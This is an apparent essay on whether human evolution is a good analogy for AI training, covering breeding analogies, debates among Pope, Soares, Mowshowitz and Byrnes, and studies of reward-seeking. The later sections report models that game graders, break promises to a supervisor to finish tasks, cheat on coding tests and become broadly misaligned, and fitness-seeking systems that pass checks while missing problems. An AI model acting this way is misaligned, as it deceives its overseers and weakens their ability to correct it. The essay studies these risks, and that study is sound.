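Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better analogy. He thinks that if breeders selected humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), they would quite likely get humans who were friendly and corrigible across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at abilities far beyond ours.

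A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders control a dog's surroundings as well as its mating, much as developers choose both the training text and the tasks. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing human faces makes them release oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. Dogs of many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. On this view, whether dogs maximize their genetic fitness is the wrong test, because people bred them to get on with people.

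The critic thinks gradient descent should do even better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variation, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. A genome also can't easily contain an idea as abstract as "what humans would want from a companion", whereas a language model can describe that idea in detail. The critic admits that a model could understand the idea without caring about it, but developers can at least try to connect the two through training.

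Deliberate selection would have been too slow to keep pace with the fall in human births. Suppose a breeder wanted to restore large families in a population averaging two children, with births distributed randomly among women. If only the tenth of women with the most children could be mothers of the next generation, and each counted equally, they would average about 4.75 children, which is 2.75 above the population average. With a heritability of 0.2, the population average would rise by 0.55 children per generation. Undoing a fall of four children would therefore take about seven generations, while the fall itself took perhaps three. Rounds of AI training follow one another faster than generations do in breeding or natural selection, and this may matter more than who does the selecting.

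Breeding has also had unwanted results, such as the breathing problems that came with the flat faces people wanted in bulldogs and pugs. Even a perfectly loyal dog might be a bad ruler. The critic who proposed the analogy imagines superintelligent dogs replacing humans with owners who were better at playing and giving affection, while still pursuing something very close to what people had bred into them.

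Another critic complained that the book doesn't answer Christiano's objection, although Yudkowsky had called Christiano's essay as a whole a solid contribution. A MIRI staff member, stressing that the answer was a personal one, replied with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange but can hide in green leaves because their prey can't easily tell the two colours apart. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see and had no effect on how visible they were to anyone else. In the same way, developers can select only for what their tests detect. A dog breeder starts with an animal whose nature is well known, but an AI could pass the same tests in a huge number of ways, most of them unlike what its developers had in mind.

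The staff member's critic thought this proved too little, because neural networks don't choose at random among all the ways of passing a test. Training tends to find simple solutions, so somebody has to show that the simplest one is bad, however many strange ones exist. The staff member accepted that this tendency is real but doubted that it is strong enough. Both agreed that nobody yet knows how to choose training data that reliably produce the goals developers want.

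The criterion can also be wrong from the start. Companies want people to enjoy using their chatbots, and a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions may score well on that. Competition adds further selection. *The Selfish Machine* recounts an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems already vary, form lines of descent and compete in a market, and so evolve by natural selection, which he says tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures. The essay accepts that these minimum conditions hold but denies that they must lead to selfishness, since selection can work in very different ways. Still, a developer has less control than a dog breeder if it selects for friendliness while customers and investors select for something else.

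Dog breeders also remain much cleverer than their dogs. Christiano's optimistic case depends on capable and friendly people continuing to run the programme. Breeding provides no example of animals that came to understand the programme better than the breeder, and that is the situation people most want to know about with advanced AI.

### How much one precedent can prove

Pope would leave evolution out of AI forecasts because he thinks the cause of the human jump is absent from AI development. Mowshowitz objects that this standard of evidence would rule out most arguments from precedent, since the exact mechanism nearly always differs between cases. He adds that if EVO-Inc. had built the world's best-selling cars with landmines for hubcaps, people would have learned something important about whether companies notice obvious dangers.

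Soares thinks that general facts about learning systems caused the human jump and the break with fitness, and will cause something similar in AI. Pope replies that the human case is strong evidence for such facts only if the jump and the break would have been unlikely without them. Pope thinks both were almost certain either way, because of how evolution works.

Suppose someone begins with a 20% belief in Soares's general causes, and that these causes would have made the human case certain. The updated belief is

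0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*q*)

where *q* is the chance of the human case without them. If *q* is 0.05, belief rises to 83%. If *q* is 0.5, it rises to 33%. If *q* is 1, as Pope thinks, it stays at 20%.

Mowshowitz imagines a world in which civilization took millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to spread their genes. People in that world would have less reason to fear a sharp left turn, so not living in it must give us more. The logic is sound, but the increase may be very small. Pope considers such a world practically impossible, and if he is right, not observing it tells us almost nothing.

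Pope's value for *q* seems too high, given how uncertain the causes of the human jump are. Jan Kulveit's rival account, for example, proposes a different mechanism. But the human case doesn't fully support Soares's theory either, because the theory predicts that abilities leap and alignment fails at the same time, and in England the two were about a century apart. Human history is probably some evidence for a general danger, though much less than the 83% example suggests.

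Mowshowitz also goes through the three conditions. He says it doesn't matter whether a developer creates an inner learner deliberately, and he sees no need for a billionfold advantage if the learner is simply better at the relevant tasks. He also says supervision may be present but too weak. Reproduction, for example, has always put some limit on culture. Religious orders that forbade children had none of their own to recruit, so they stayed small. He thinks this limit worked better when culture changed slowly.

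Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for repeating the human case by the same mechanism, not for every way AI could go wrong. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read some of Pope's claims too broadly, but still didn't see why the parallel needed such exact conditions. Pope's clarification is reasonable, and it makes his conclusion more modest than it first sounds. An AI project could meet none of his three conditions and still produce a dangerous system for reasons unrelated to human evolution.

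### Ev leaves for 100,000 years

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, although he thinks it is fine as an example of what learning systems can do. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he compares the human genome to the code that developers write, a person's lifetime learning to training, and an adult to a trained model. Evolution would correspond, at most, to an automated search for a few good settings in the code.

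Byrnes replaces evolution with a designer called Ev to keep what he finds useful in the human case. Ev is a demigod who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted people to have high genetic fitness. She gave them brains that could learn, and then chose their innate drives. Pain would keep them from injury, and a taste for sugar would get them to eat. She tested groups of people in Africa and fixed what didn't work, then left and returned in 2025.

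Ev represents the programmers of a future AI, and her people represent the AI. Her long absence represents a period in which AIs work things out and act without humans understanding and approving each step.

Much of what people do now would surprise her. Some care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the drives she gave them and change them, using Ozempic for hunger, Adderall for attention and hormones for fertility. People have also made ice cream and television widespread. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore the land around them, but many now explore video games instead. Byrnes notes that many of these inventions satisfy the old drives more directly than anything in her test environment could. He doesn't think every person wants this, and he has no wish to take cocaine himself, but he thinks cultures tend to move in that direction as technology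 improves.

Byrnes leaves open whether Ev, the fictional designer of humans, should be pleased. Readers can give her any goal that would have led her to design the same people. Depending on that goal, she might be delighted or horrified if humans replaced their DNA with a better molecule. Byrnes needs only the claim that a careful designer would have failed to predict what her creations went on to want and do, so he avoids much of the dispute about whether humans count as an evolutionary success.

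Byrnes thinks no other species has changed its own situation as much or as fast as humans have. He expects that another 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more, so he rejects the idea that the human case was a single jump from no science to some. He thinks an AI that could produce ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them without limit would also keep creating new situations for itself.

Byrnes's story does assume that 5,000 generations are too few for much evolution, so that Ev's design stays fixed, but this isn't true of real humans. Ancient DNA shows that selection changed hundreds of places in the human genome within the last 18,000 years. The assumption is fair in a story about a designer who has left, but it removes the outer loop completely, whereas real selection continued slowly.

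Supervision is therefore the weak point of the story, as Byrnes recognizes, because real developers needn't leave for 100,000 years. He concedes that the situation would be very different if they watched closely and could look inside a system or correct it while it worked. He has less faith in testing before release, noting that he has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future, even though he has seen an enormous amount of human behaviour and can examine his own mind.

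But he isn't confident that close supervision will last. He argues that people now check ideas and decide what to build on because AI can't do this well enough by itself. Once it can, keeping humans involved in every step will be slow. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that AI can replace human alignment researchers before it reaches the dangerous stage, since an AI able to replace them would already have reached it.

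Optimists reply that supervisors can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. Most people don't know how to make a new plague, but they know they don't want one. If an AI learns such preferences properly, they can guide it even where its abilities exceed any human's, and it can ask when it is unsure. One commenter adds that language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy, a far more detailed guide to human wishes than the handful of drives Ev used.

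Byrnes accepts that an AI with a robust wish to be helpful could behave well in many situations, but he doubts that the wish would survive repeated changes in the AI's ideas and options. Ev's story can't settle this, because she never tried to make people care about fitness directly. Developers do try to make models care about what people want, so her failure is little evidence of whether they will succeed.

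### How close present systems are

The table compares human evolution with AI training as developers mostly practise it now, and with an AI that keeps learning for long periods while people rarely check it.

| Condition | Human evolution | Present AI training | AI that learns continuously with little oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inner goals | Yes, because drives reward food and sex rather than fitness | Possible, but developers reward the behaviour they want directly | More likely, especially if it chooses its own data |
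| Imbalance of optimization | Roughly a billion brain updates per generation | No comparable imbalance in learning, though long reasoning adds many steps | Could become very large |
| Speed of correction | Centuries | Fast once developers notice a problem | Slow, or absent if nobody is watching |
| Self-made new options | Many, through culture | Some, and growing as models work as agents | Many |
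| Foresight of the designer | None | Some | Some at the start, then less as the AI's options multiply |

Present training differs from evolution in every row, most of all in the speed of correction. The last column looks much more like the human case, though even there the designers would begin with some foresight. The analogy is therefore more relevant to what AI could become than to how most models have learned so far.

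Some systems have already moved in that direction. Byrnes cites programs such as AlphaProof, which search for mathematical proofs and check them with separate software. In principle, they can keep improving from their own attempts without a person judging each one.

Mathematics is a special case because software can check a proof with complete reliability. Byrnes thought the bigger step would be an AI that could judge its own ideas in fields with no such checker, such as business, law or military strategy. Such an AI could keep building on its own ideas in almost any field.

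AI also does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Pope thought this could greatly speed up progress, but did not expect it to break existing alignment methods. In 2023 he listed eight of those methods and 11 recent advances in AI ability, and predicted that none of the advances would clash catastrophically with any of the methods. Mowshowitz replied that all of this concerned systems of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about what happens after a large jump. He also thought that many copies of AI systems doing research at machine speed could produce such a jump within a few years.

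The way models learn and are corrected has changed less. Byrnes pointed out that a person can permanently drop a belief they see is wrong, whereas a released model kept such a correction only until the conversation ended. Most lasting changes to a model still happen in training that its developers control. Developers can stop a model, change its data and retrain it, which nobody could do to humanity.

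But problems get harder to notice as models do more by themselves. If a company ran 1,000 agents at once for a week, they would do as much work as one agent running nonstop for 19 years. No person could read all of that as it happened. Software could check any proof the agents finished, but it couldn't show the developers what else the agents had tried, or why.

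## What continued feedback does to the goals of trained models

A developer corrects a model through a grader, which scores the model's outputs. The grader might be software that runs tests on code or a second model trained on people's preferences. Critics of the evolution argument hope this feedback can keep the model behaving as developers intend, because it never has to stop. Recent experiments suggest that feedback can make behaviour closely match what the grader rewards, but graders don't always reward what developers want.

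In 2022, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The usual remedy is to move the coin around during training, so that running right is no longer enough to earn the reward.

### Whom the model is trying to please

Moving the coin won't help if the model has learned to work out what its grader rewards. Such a model will go to the coin wherever the developer puts it, and score as well as a model whose goal is to reach the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, call this reward-seeking. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

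To test whether a model sides with its grader, the researchers change what it believes. They take two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy reads that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other reads the reverse. If the first copy then puts finishing tasks ahead of honesty more often than the second, the model is siding with the grader.

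The researchers don't just state these preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve them or suspect a test. They found that gpt-5.5 suspected a test and submitted the code it thought users would prefer. The documents also never describe how AI models respond to the grader, since a model might just imitate the description.

Each copy has to read about two authorities because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It decided that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version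 had learned to please.

They then tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. In one coding task, the model explicitly promises a supervisor to be honest and then has to break the promise to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts in each case.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
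|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint produced both the most and the least honest behaviour in the table. Its honesty had come to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. In the 9% case, the model kept its promise even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

The documents probably didn't teach the later checkpoint to break promises. It had broken them about as often before it read any, so the larger effect was the fall to 9%. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its previous level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

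Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for most of their comparisons, because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the gap is the log-odds for one copy minus those for the other. On this scale, the gap in the promise test grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The researchers also tested trivial coding choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. When they set the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on whatever they read. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

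The checkpoints came from a run aimed at improving abilities, without safety training, so we can't infer from them how the o3 that people used would have behaved. The effect also may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and the two models differ in many ways, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

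Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so some of its success in training seems to have depended on attention to the grader.

### Toward the reward and away from the intention

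People who choose small families have moved away from what natural selection rewards, whereas the later o3 checkpoints moved toward what training rewards, even where this conflicted with what their developers wanted.

One likely reason is that apes knew nothing about genes, so they couldn't try to spread them. A language model can learn from its training text how developers train and grade models, and it can sometimes find the grader's code among its files. It can therefore pursue the reward directly, much as Yudkowsky's imagined creatures pursue reproduction.

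Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on the current task is only one of several goals close to what training selects for, and that if an AI might plausibly pursue that one, it might equally pursue the others. Soares could fairly say that humans aren't fitness maximizers, but it may be less safe to say this of a heavily trained model.

These results count somewhat against Yudkowsky's claim that training hard on an exact criterion doesn't make that criterion the model's goal, but they don't refute it, because the test measures behaviour rather than final goals. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or because approval prevents training from removing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference would matter a lot once the grader no longer had power over the model.

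Byrnes compares AI training to one person's lifetime of learning, with pleasure and pain as the feedback, which may be a closer parallel than human evolution. In this comparison, people who turned to ice cream and video games did roughly what the o3 checkpoints did by finding more direct ways to get the reward than a designer would have wanted.

Continued feedback should still prevent the failure that Soares illustrates with condoms, at least where the grader can see it. A model that starts to pursue something unrelated to its reward will lose reward, and training will change it. But suppose the grader rewards the wrong answer in five cases out of 100. A model that follows the grader perfectly will misbehave in those five cases, however long training continues, and a model that does what the developers want will lose reward in them, so training will push it toward the grader's mistakes.

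### An equation from evolutionary biology

The similarity between training and selection can be stated exactly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat every pair of a prompt and a possible answer as a member of a population. Each training step makes some pairs more probable and others less. Let ω be a pair's new probability divided by its old one, and let *s* measure how much of some trait the answer shows. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

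Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ωΔ*s*)

This is the Price equation, with ω in place of the number of offspring. Gwern used the equation to argue that selection doesn't favour a species' continued existence. The average of ω is always 1, so there is no need to divide by it. The second term is zero for any trait that can be read from the answer itself, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

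For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes those answers 10% more probable and the rest 10% less probable. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 55%. The share rises if agreeing answers earn more reward, even if the developer didn't mean to reward agreement.

Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. The breathing problems of flat-faced dogs are a similar side effect of breeding.

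To test the equation, they trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, except in one set of runs that had no hints. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run used 1,600 questions, and the model attempted each one eight times. They then gave the model 512 test questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

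Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The change closely matched what the Price equation predicted from the shifting probabilities of individual answers. This makes sense for a model that is bad at arithmetic, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and it does better by following hints that are right more often than that.

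A developer could probably correct a model's habit of following hints by making more of the training hints wrong, because the model would then lose reward. Reward-seeking is harder to correct because a reward-seeking model would stop following the hints as soon as they stopped leading to reward.

### Why varied training might make it worse

Developers vary their training partly to avoid mistakes like the one with the coin, but variety may also favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours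 strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit that works only there or through a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely than each habit. Training consists of 20 updates, and each one doubles the weight of whatever it strengthens.

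If there is only one kind of task, the habit and the general strategy both double 20 times, and the habit stays 1,000 times more likely. With two kinds of task, each habit doubles only ten times, while the general strategy still doubles 20 times. The general strategy therefore gains a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, over each habit and becomes about equally likely. With four kinds, each habit doubles five times, so the general strategy gains a factor of 2<sup>15</sup> and becomes about 33 times more likely than each habit.

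The calculation assumes that what the model learns about pleasing one grader carries over completely to the others. If little carries over, variety gives the general strategy much less of an advantage. The calculation also assumes that seeking reward is the only general strategy. A sincere wish to do what the user asked would also help in many kinds of task, and variety would favour it in the same way. Training would reward both equally until a grader made a mistake.

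*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant. Plotting the starting probability against the variety needed on logarithmic scales gives roughly a straight line, so each tenfold fall in the probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. This is a hypothesis about how training works, and the exact line is not a forecast for a real model.

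### Would developers see it coming?

In the o3 run, the average tendency to side with the grader trended upward across checkpoints, which looks more like gradual drift than a sharp left turn. But an average over 14 evaluations could hide sudden changes in some of them. The promise test's figures are for an earlier and a later checkpoint, so they can't show what happened in between.

Steady pressure can also produce a change that looks sudden. Suppose a trait starts in one answer in a million, and each update raises its odds by 10%.

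| Updates | Share of answers showing the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 72 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 170 | 92% |

After 72 updates, a test of 300 answers would have about a three in four chance of finding no examples of the trait. Within another 100 updates, the trait would appear in more than nine answers out of ten, even though the pressure had stayed the same throughout. Similarly, a small-family norm can spread unnoticed for a long time before birth rates fall.

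Developers might get earlier warning of a trait by testing whether training favours it, as well as whether the model already shows it. They could deliberately produce some answers that show the trait and check whether training makes them more probable. The method of contrasting beliefs doesn't rely on the grader making a mistake, so it could also reveal reward-seeking while the model still behaves well.

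Without such tests, reward-seeking could make the correction ratio very large, because developers can't detect reward-seeking from ordinary behaviour as long as the grader rewards what they want.

### When more training helps

Training a model to cheat can strengthen its reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

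In a 2025 Anthropic study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests. An outside team found some of the same effect when it tried to repeat the study with programming-contest problems, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

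Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made Anthropic's model behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model then no longer learns that defying its instructions earns reward. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy because it can still have unwanted effects in other situations.

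These results suggest that developers can undo some of the damage, but it is less clear what retraining changes in the model. The model may now give more weight to what its developers want, or it may have learned that graders check for misbehaviour in more places than it had predicted. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This result would make sense if training had partly taught the model when to behave. Developers could investigate by testing how the model responds to contrasting beliefs before and after retraining.

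The difference would matter most in work that nobody can check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the main near-term danger is AI systems that try to do well only in ways people can verify. A company might ask such a system to help make its successor safe and get work that passes every test but misses problems the tests don't cover.

Redwood Research also warns that these motives may change after release. Copies of a model can influence one another, for example through shared context, and selfish, short-term goals could become more coordinated and ambitious. This would be closer to the human case than anything in the o3 experiments, because the goals would change through what the models learned from each other, without further training.
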